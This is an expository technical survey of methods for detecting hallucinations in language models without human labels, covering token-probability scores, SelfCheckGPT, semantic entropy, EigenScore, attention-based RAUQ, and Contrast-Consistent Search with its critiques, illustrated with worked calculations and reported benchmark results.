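*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should put most of its probability on "footballer", because Messi probably appears many times in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally plausible, so the probability is spread across them and the sampled word is likely to be false.

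For a response of $m$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the usual scores are the sequence probability, the perplexity and the minimum token probability:

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i,\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_{\min}=\min_i p_i$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the sequence probability is 0.144 and the minimum token probability is 0.2. The average of $-\ln p_i$ is 0.646, so the perplexity is $e^{0.646}\approx 1.91$. On average, the tokens were about as hard to predict as a choice between two equally likely options. Some toolkits report the inverse of perplexity, here 0.52, because it always lies between 0 and 1.

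Entropy also takes account of the tokens the model could have produced but didn't. At position $i$ it is

$$H_i=-\sum_{w}p_i(w)\,\ln p_i(w)$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the token with probability 0.2 had a single rival with probability 0.8. The entropy at that position is then 0.50 nats, and the sampling procedure happened to draw the less likely option. If it had four rivals that were just as likely, the entropy is 1.61 nats, and no option stood out. The minimum token probability is 0.2 in both cases. A detector usually takes the average or the maximum of $H_i$ over the response. Computing it exactly requires the full distribution, and an API may return only the top few tokens (five, in the case of the GPT-3 model that Manakul and colleagues used).

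Variation in wording distorts all these scores. Suppose a model always names Paris as the capital of France but is equally likely to begin its answer with any of four tokens. The first token then has a probability of 0.25, so the answer looks doubtful even though its content never changes. A wrong answer that the model always phrases the same way would look more reliable.

The other problem is that short answers automatically look more certain, because each extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points this out. Averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, removes this effect but can hide a low-probability token among high-probability ones. If the model first restates the question, adding five tokens with probability 0.99 to the three above, the perplexity falls from 1.91 to 1.28,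 while the minimum token probability stays at 0.2.

Researchers disagree about whether to correct for length. Farquhar and colleagues did so because it helped in their preliminary experiments, but concede that it has little theoretical justification. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that the correction can introduce a new bias. On mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that it lowered the AUROC of sequence likelihood, and that solution length was a competitive signal by itself, perhaps because longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong. For models that answer questions about images, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reports only small and inconsistent effects on short answers, but the corrected version of its method did best on long ones. TokenSAR, a more selective correction, gives a token more weight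 if deleting it would change the meaning of the answer.

The best score also depends on the task. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared the minimum token probability with the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the inverse of perplexity) on answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The minimum did better on the four multiple-choice and factual datasets, and the mean did better on the two arithmetic ones. The minimum probably has an advantage on short factual answers because one or two tokens usually state the fact.

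These scores generally beat chance, but not by much. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) tested sequence likelihood on three open models and four datasets and found AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.70. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports 0.62 to 0.71 for perplexity with Llama 3 8B.

If a developer can't see a closed model's probabilities, they can run its text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this measures the wrong model's uncertainty, and results from Manakul and colleagues support the objection. They had people rate the accuracy of passages by GPT-3, then compared the ratings with a score based on each sentence's least likely token. The correlation was 0.58 when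 the score was calculated from GPT-3's own probabilities and −0.23 when it was calculated from LLaMA 30B's. Using LLaMA's entropy instead raised the correlation to 0.36, still well below the 0.52 from GPT-3's entropy.

### Asking a model whether the answer is right

P(True) scores an answer by having the model judge whether it is true. In the version Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model first samples several answers. A new prompt lists them as brainstormed ideas, adds the answer to be judged, and offers two options, "(a) True" and "(b) False". The score is the probability of "a" as the next token. For GPT-4, whose probabilities were unavailable, the researchers ran a yes-or-no version of the prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the score. Their prompts for the open models also included up to 20 solved examples, without which P(True) is unsupervised.

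The accuracy of P(True) varies widely between models. It averaged an AUROC of 0.698 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues and seemed to improve with model size. Ciosek and colleagues used the same procedure with Llama 2 7B and got 0.44 to 0.47 on all four datasets, which is worse than chance because the model tended to give "True" a higher probability for wrong answers than for right ones. They got 0.41 to 0.71 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.65 to 0.84 with Mistral Small 24B. The largest model did best, but it was also newer than the other two and came from a different developer, so size may not be the reason.

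A user who sees only text can ask the model for its confidence, such as a percentage. The model samples this number as text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. If a model writes "90%" after nearly everything, the number cannot rank its answers. Confidence expressed in words has the same weakness. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) made GPT-3 begin its answers with a set phrase. On HotpotQA, it was right 36.7% of the time after "It must be" and 36.3% after "I am not sure but it could be". Assured and hesitant wording can therefore introduce about equally accurate answers, though the experiment does not test confidence that a model states unprompted, because the researchers chose the phrases. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models' expressions of certainty are poorly calibrated.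 Stated confidence should be checked against labelled responses before it is used as a detector.

An LLM grader can also judge a response without a reference. Bouchard and Chauhan gave a grader the question and the proposed answer and allowed three replies, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure", which they scored as 1, 0 and 0.5. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each graded their own answers and the other's. On Gemini's answers to SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems, the better grader had an AUROC of 0.51. On several datasets, withholding the answers the grader rated low barely improved accuracy.

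That prompt allowed the grader to write only its verdict, which may explain part of the failure. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) measured how much it helps to let the model reason first. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased 26,803 factual sentences, then made a false copy of each by changing one key phrase, such as turning a musician from Scotland into one from Ireland. The same model then judged all the sentences. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, so this test also used some labels.

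| Model | Recall, verdict only | Recall, reasoning first | Precision, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 89.2% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still missed four false sentences in ten. Its recall was above 80% for geography and companies and below 40% for people and entertainment. Recall was generally higher for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more visits. A model therefore seems least reliable as a grader on obscure subjects, where its own answers are also more likely to be wrong.

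The precision figures come from a test in which half the sentences were false. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall and precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the true sentences. If only 10% of the sentences were false and it flagged true and false sentences at the same rates, its precision would be about 37%.

The false sentences were also artificial. When Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the altered phrase and asked the model to fill it in, it chose the same false phrase only 3.2% of the time. That is four times the rate expected by chance, but it means the model would not have made most of these errors on its own. The graders in both studies are also at least two years old, so newer models may well do better.

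### SelfCheckGPT

Checking an answer against further sampled answers requires only the model's text output, so it works with closed models. SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Manakul and colleagues, generates a response at low randomness, samples $N$ more responses to the same prompt, and compares each sentence of the first response with all the samples. A sentence's score is low if it agrees with most of the samples and high if they contradict it or leave it out.

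SelfCheckGPT describes five ways to compare a sentence in a model's answer with other answers sampled from the same prompt. The most accurate asks an LLM grader whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. For example, if the grader answers "No" for 14 of 20 samples and "Yes" for the other 6, the claim that a politician studied law scores 0.7. A true but minor detail will also score high if few of the samples mention it.

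The entailment version, which needs less compute, uses each sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and averages the probability of contradiction. It ignores the "neutral" outcome and rescales the other two, so a sample that never mentions the fact still raises or lowers the score. The other versions compare word embeddings (BERTScore), generate multiple-choice questions and check whether the samples lead to the same answers, or measure how rarely the sentence's rarest word appears in the samples. The word count treats synonyms as unrelated, but *SelfCheck-Eval*, a 2026 successor, counts words with very similar embeddings together.

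To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and drew 20 further samples for each at temperature 1. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences to be entirely hallucinated, 33.1% partly inaccurate and 27.0% accurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which for a random detector equals the base rate. In the second column, only entirely hallucinated sentences count as errors, and passages that were entirely fabricated are left out. The last column gives the correlation between a method's average score for a passage and the human ratings.

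| Method | AUC-PR, all inaccurate sentences | AUC-PR, harder test | Correlation by passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.297 | – |
| GPT-3's average token log probability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3's minimum token probability | 0.875 | 0.359 | 0.578 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.582 |
| SelfCheckGPT, questions | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.611 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.647 |
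| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.741 |
| SelfCheckGPT, LLM grader | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.783 |

The entailment and grader versions clearly beat token probabilities. On the main test, the other three versions did worse than using the probability of GPT-3's least likely token. The scores in the first column are very high partly because GPT-3 was often wrong, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 0.73.

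The researchers also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, which turns SelfCheckGPT into a reference-based check. With the LLM grader, this hardly changed the score in the first column (0.936), but it raised the harder score from 0.532 to 0.653 and the correlation from 0.783 to 0.859. The samples were almost as good as a reference for separating accurate from inaccurate sentences, but noticeably worse for finding fabricated sentences in a partly accurate passage.

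Joo and colleagues tried to detect errors with only one extra answer. They asked the question again with an uncertain phrase at the start of the answer and checked whether the content changed. With "I am not sure but it could be", 88% of the right answers to HotpotQA questions and 45% of the wrong ones stayed the same. Flagging every change would therefore catch 55% of the errors and wrongly flag about 12% of the right answers. "It must be" separated the two groups about equally well, with 83% and 33% unchanged, so the method seems to work because the prompt changes, not because the phrase expresses doubt.

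### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* the following year. It avoids the wording problem by grouping answers before measuring their spread:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. It also gives one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and this is the answer that the researchers mark as right or wrong.
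2. **Group.** An entailment model compares the sampled answers. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. The program takes the answers in turn and compares each one with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.
3. **Compute the entropy.** Each group $c$ gets a probability $P(c)$, and the score is

$$SE=-\sum_{c}P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

The entailment has to run both ways because one answer can be more specific than another. "She was born in Paris in 1921" implies "She was born in Paris", but the reverse doesn't hold. The entailment model also needs the question as input. The word "Paris" alone does not imply "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

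In the main version, $P(c)$ is the sum of the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. The discrete version uses each group's share of the answers. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

$$SE=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90\text{ nats}$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. The entropy is highest, at $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, when all ten answers have different meanings. It doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so a model that answers "Sydney" ten times when asked for the capital of Australia gets the same entropy as one that answers "Canberra" ten times.

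The score describes the question, not any particular answer. In the example with three groups, it is 0.90 whether the user received the answer that appeared in six samples or the one that appeared in only one. The share of samples that agree with the answer the user received would distinguish the two cases, at 60% and 10%.

Scores from different implementations are not interchangeable either, so a threshold chosen for one tool would be meaningless in another. Li and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which turns 0.90 nats into 1.30 bits. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence score, in this case 0.61.

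Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic. Some of the questions come with passages, which they withheld because models that saw the passages made too few errors to study. GPT-4 marked the answers against the reference answers.

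Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which doesn't group the answers by meaning, had 0.691, so grouping added about 0.10. Semantic entropy's average for each of the three model families was between 0.78 and 0.81. Every wrong answer counted as an error to detect, including consistent errors, which semantic entropy is not designed to catch. The researchers therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

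### Samples, temperature and the entailment model

Most current work draws five or ten samples, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). The right number depends on how rare the disagreements are. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and something else otherwise, all the samples will repeat the error 81% of the time with two samples, 59% with five, and 35% with ten. More samples also let the score take more values. With only two, the answers either agree or disagree, so the discrete entropy can only be 0 or 0.69.

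The gains from sampling more answers diminish quickly. Manakul and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT's scores, with ChatGPT as the grader, had a correlation of 0.765 with human ratings when using four samples and 0.783 when using 20.

Temperature controls how random the samples are. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three one-word answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. At 0.1, the first answer has a probability above 0.99. This is why researchers use a high temperature for the samples and a low one for the answer they mark. *HACK* (2025) keeps the original settings of 1 and 0.1, while Li and colleagues use 0.8 and 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method very sensitive to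 the details of sampling, but a threshold chosen at one temperature may be wrong at another.

The entailment model determines which answers are grouped together, and it can err in both directions. If it separates answers that agree, a correct response looks uncertain, as with the BSkyB question described earlier, where some samples gave the full launch date and others only the year. Questions with several right answers also make correct responses look uncertain, because the different answers end up in separate groups. Li and colleagues attribute weak results on NQ-Open to this problem. If the entailment model merges answers that differ in one important character, such as KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, it hides a confabulation.

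Farquhar and colleagues compared DeBERTa, a small specialised model, with general language models prompted to judge entailment. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with people's. DeBERTa remains common in later work because it is free to run. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), which covers several languages, groups answers whose multilingual embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75 instead of using an entailment model. This is simpler, but embedding similarity can miss a changed date, as it can when used to check claims against documents.

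### Fewer samples and softer groups

The discrete estimate of semantic entropy is too low when there are few samples. If a model has answered twice and both answers agree, the estimate is 0, although a third answer might well differ. Ciosek and colleagues correct this with Bayesian statistics. They start from a prior belief about how probability is distributed over the possible meanings, update it with the samples, and report the average entropy under the updated belief. In the basic version, with $K$ possible meanings, counts $c_1,\dots,c_K$ that add up to $N$, and a prior weight $\alpha$ on each meaning, the estimate is

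$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\psi(K\alpha+N+1)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function closely related to the logarithm. With three possible meanings and $\alpha=1$, two matching answers give an estimate of 0.78 nats, and ten matching answers bring it down to 0.47.

The full method also estimates the number of possible meanings from 200 other prompts, which need no labels, and uses the probability of each sampled answer as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, and with three possible meanings the entropy can't exceed 0.23 nats. So even one sample can be informative, without any comparison of answers.

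The method can also decide when to stop. It keeps sampling until the variance of its estimate falls to a chosen level, so easy questions get fewer samples than hard ones. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, apparently by mistake.)

On three open models and four datasets, this approach needed 41% fewer samples on average to reach the same AUROC as the original estimators. With a fixed number of samples, its advantage was largest when there were very few. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate had an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples, compared with 0.670 for the discrete estimate. With five samples, the AUROCs were 0.763 and 0.734. On Mistral Small's answers to SQuAD questions, however, plain sequence likelihood scored 0.698, higher than the 0.667 of the Bayesian estimate with two samples. The method also needs sequence probabilities, so it can't be used with many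 closed models. For the original method, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, gives every sample equal weight when probabilities are missing, which is equivalent to using the discrete version.

Kernel Language Entropy changes how answers are grouped. It replaces the yes-or-no decision about whether two answers match with a degree of similarity, so a date and its year can count as nearly the same. For Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.760 on TriviaQA, 0.670 on SQuAD and 0.710 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.778, 0.705 and 0.676 for semantic entropy. Kernel Language Entropy did better only on NQ-Open, where yes-or-no matching had split up correct answers. But these gaps are weak evidence, because the paper gives two sets of results for semantic entropy on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, that differ by more than these gaps, by up to 0.086.

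Li and colleagues change the model instead of the detector. They had noticed that Llama 3 8B repeated about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD identically in all ten samples. To make its answers vary more, they fine-tuned it on several paraphrases of each correct answer. Variation increased most where the model was wrong. At a threshold that left 80% of correct answers unflagged, 33.7% of the hallucinations on NQ-Open escaped detection before this training and 19.0% afterwards. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. Sampling at a higher temperature did not work as well.

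This training reduced the accuracy of Llama's answers on TriviaQA from 69.3% to 60.8%. A second version, which trained the model to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones, kept accuracy at 69.5%. Both versions need access to the model's weights and questions with reference answers, so the training is supervised even though the detector is unsupervised.

### Long responses

Semantic entropy suits answers that make one claim. Two biographies of the same person will differ in meaning even if every sentence in both is true, because one may begin with the person's family and the other with their career. Regenerating one sentence at a time has the same problem.

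Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions. A language model splits the response into claims and writes six questions that each claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions. Suppose the claim is that an architect moved to Boston, and one question asks where she moved after graduating. If the new answers are Boston, Chicago and Boston, then counting the original claim there are three answers of Boston and one of Chicago, and the entropy for that question is 0.56 nats. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigns the maximum score.

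"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or simply asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. When more than the most suspicious 20% of claims were rejected, however, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). Most of the method's mistakes came from questions that didn't address the main point of the claim. The procedure is also laborious because it requires 18 new answers for every claim.

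*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler method that needs no new questions. It samples 25 complete responses and uses an entailment model to classify each one as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards the claim. The score is the entropy across these three groups. This method has a serious flaw. If all 25 samples contradict the claim, they form a single group, so the entropy is 0 and the claim looks safe. SelfCheckGPT's entailment score would be close to 1 in this case, so it is the better choice when one response disagrees with all the others.

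Hallucinations are even harder to detect in chains of reasoning. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on reasoning chains averaging more than 1,000 tokens, using questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, while SelfCheckGPT had 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.85, but semantic entropy could take two hours on a single input. The researchers selected their examples partly by agreement between repeated answers, which may have affected the scores of detectors that measure agreement. Some hallucinated chains had lower semantic entropy than correct ones because the model kept returning to the same false claim while trying to correct it.

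## Reading internal states without human labels

For each word it writes, a language model computes a hidden state of several thousand numbers, and much of the information in that state never reaches the text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *INSIDE* that comparing answers through their hidden states should detect hallucinations better than comparing their wording.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) explains why some of the lost information might concern truth. Keeping track of what is true helps a model predict text, so training should lead it to represent truth internally. But training rewards likely text, which is sometimes false, as when a web page repeats a popular misconception. A model might therefore write a falsehood while its hidden states still distinguish it from the truth.

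Hidden states carry information about answers that the model has not yet written. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used the hidden state at the last token of a question to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, and did much better than chance. But without labels, it is hard to distinguish a sign of error from everything else that a hidden state encodes.

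### Spread across several samples

EigenScore, the detector from *INSIDE*, measures disagreement among sampled answers without reading them. The model answers the question ten times, and the program takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from a middle layer. It then computes a table $\Sigma$ of covariances, which records how closely each pair of these vectors varies together. With $K$ answers, the score is

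$$E=\frac{1}{K}\ln\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\lambda_i$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma+\alpha I$, and $\alpha=0.001$ prevents the logarithm of zero. Suppose there are only two answers, and their vectors each have variance 1. If their covariance is 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.991 and 0.011, and the score is −1.91. If it is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 1.201 and 0.801, and the score rises to −0.02.

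EigenScore assumes that answers with the same meaning have similar hidden states, so it needs no entailment model. It uses the logarithm of the determinant of the hidden states' covariance matrix. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, this quantity equals their entropy up to scaling and a constant, which makes EigenScore a continuous analogue of semantic entropy.

Chen and colleagues reported these AUROCs for LLaMA 7B. They counted an answer as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of the reference answer. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap among the samples.

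| Dataset | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
| Natural Questions | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |

Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. Later tests were less favourable to EigenScore. *The Illusion of Progress* found that EigenScore correlates strongly with answer length. Using Llama 2 7B, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) measured its AUROC in *HaloScope* as 0.740 on TriviaQA but 0.519 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

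EigenScore should miss consistent errors, because they produce similar hidden states every time. Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by clipping extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer, which they suspected made its answers overconfident. For each position in the layer's vector, they stored values from 3,000 recent tokens and clipped anything in the top or bottom 0.2%. This raised EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA from 0.793 to 0.804. The gain is measured over all wrong answers, so we can't tell from it how many consistent errors clipping helped detect.

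### Attention in a single pass

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of computation, so other methods look for signs of error while the model generates a single answer. Some use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every earlier token.

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) noticed that a few attention heads usually give a lot of weight to the immediately preceding token, but much less when the model makes an error. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon", and one head's weight on the preceding token dropped sharply at that point. They attribute this to a hallucinating model relying more on general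 expectations about what usually comes next than on the words just before. Averaging over all the heads in a layer mostly hid the difference.

Their method, RAUQ, turns this pattern into a score. In each layer, it selects the head that gives the most weight to the preceding token, averaged over the response. It then computes a confidence for each token:

$$c_i=\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

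Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first token's confidence is its probability. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the previous token's confidence and the current token's probability are both 0.9. With an attention weight of 0.8, the current token's confidence is 0.81. With a weight of 0.2, it falls to 0.54. Low confidence also carries over to later tokens, which helps because a model can assign high probability to a word that follows from an earlier mistake. RAUQ averages $-\ln c_i$ over the response in each layer and reports the highest average among the layers it uses.

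Vazhentsev and colleagues used reference answers to find the pattern, but RAUQ itself needs none. They tested it on nine models and 12 datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translation. Overall, it outperformed the 15 methods they compared it with, and it added less than 1% to the computation. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out that nearly all tests like these reuse benchmarks designed to measure general ability, so they do not separate one type of hallucination from another.

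*D-Score* (2026) also needs only one pass and no trained classifier. It uses the shape of the path that the hidden states trace through the model. The paper defines a hallucination as a claim that is false or uncertain according to the model's own internal knowledge. This definition excludes misconceptions that the model represents as true, so a good result on this task would be little evidence that the method detects consistent errors.

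### Opposite scores for a statement and its negation

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, tries to find truth itself instead of uncertainty. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so the method searches for a direction in the hidden states along which the two get complementary scores:

1. **Write contrast pairs.** Each yes-or-no question becomes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
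2. **Extract the hidden states.** The model reads both texts, and the program takes the hidden state of each one's last token.
3. **Remove the effect of the answer word.** The program subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and does the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the word at the end.
4. **Fit a probe.** The probe is a linear function of the hidden state, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. For each pair, it produces $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

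$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises the uninformative solution in which both probabilities are 0.5. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

The loss is zero for probabilities of 1 and 0 and also for 0 and 1, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This step used labels, and it meant that no reported accuracy could fall below 50%. They also outline a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and".

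CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. In another test, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This fits the idea that a model can represent a right answer while writing a wrong one, although the prompt had little effect on most of the other models.

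CCS needs no labels, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that someone must still construct a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. Free-form responses do not provide such cases. When Du and colleagues trained a version of CCS on Llama 2 7B's own answers, its AUROC ranged from 0.513 on CoQA to 0.804 on TyDiQA-GP, a reading comprehension dataset.

### Truth, or whatever stands out most

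The main objection to CCS is that many features besides truth have opposite values for a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the statement and 0 for its negation when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Each pair adds up to 1 with full confidence, so the loss is zero, but the outputs contain no information about the answers. A second theorem shows that for any probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is another probe that has the same loss and classifies them that way.

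The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that they can be linear. The researchers therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice. They also tested two standard unsupervised techniques on the same contrast pairs: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means clustering.

One experiment tested whether PCA, k-means and CCS could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. All three did well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means had learned to separate the prompts by the added word, and so had many of the CCS probes, which differed from one another only in their random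 starting values.

A more realistic version inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers concede that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer word. In a third test, the prompt never gave Alice's view of the item in question. It showed her classifying texts correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one.

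CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict, even though PCA does not use the consistency between a statement and its negation. This suggests the results come mostly from the contrast pairs and little from CCS's loss function. A probe trained on true labels worked well in all the experiments, so the internal states still contained information about the right answer.

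Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features are likely to behave like truth, so a person could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt this because a model must represent the beliefs of many people and groups to predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses distracting features by grouping contrast pairs with similar hidden states and subtracting the averages within each group. If all the "Banana" pairs form one group and all the "Shed" pairs another, the subtraction removes the difference between the two groups. This helps only if the groups reflect the distracting feature. If they instead separated questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no, the subtraction would also remove the signal the probe is meant to find.

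The problem persists with newer models and other methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1. When they asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Distracting features such as extra punctuation also reduced performance on mathematics problems. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labelled data from an easier task, helped only sometimes.

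The same study tested unbalanced training sets, which matter particularly for hallucination detection because most responses from a good model are correct. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets between the two answers, but balancing a set of model responses would require knowing which ones are correct. No method in the study worked reliably with unbalanced training sets.

### Learning from pseudo-labels

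Another way to avoid human labelling is to generate labels automatically and train a classifier on them. This method falls between supervised and unsupervised detection, because the classifier learns from labelled examples but nobody has checked the labels against the truth. Once trained, the classifier needs only one pass through the language model.

**HaloScope** gets its pseudo-labels from the geometry of hidden states. Du and colleagues collect a model's responses to many questions, take one hidden state $f_i$ for each, and subtract the average. They then find the $k$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ along which the states vary most, with singular values $\sigma_j$ measuring the variation, and score each response by

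$$\zeta_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle f_i,v_j\rangle^2$$

where $\langle f_i,v_j\rangle$ is the position of the response along direction $v_j$. Responses above a threshold get the pseudo-label "hallucinated", and the rest get "truthful". Finally, a small neural network learns to predict these labels.

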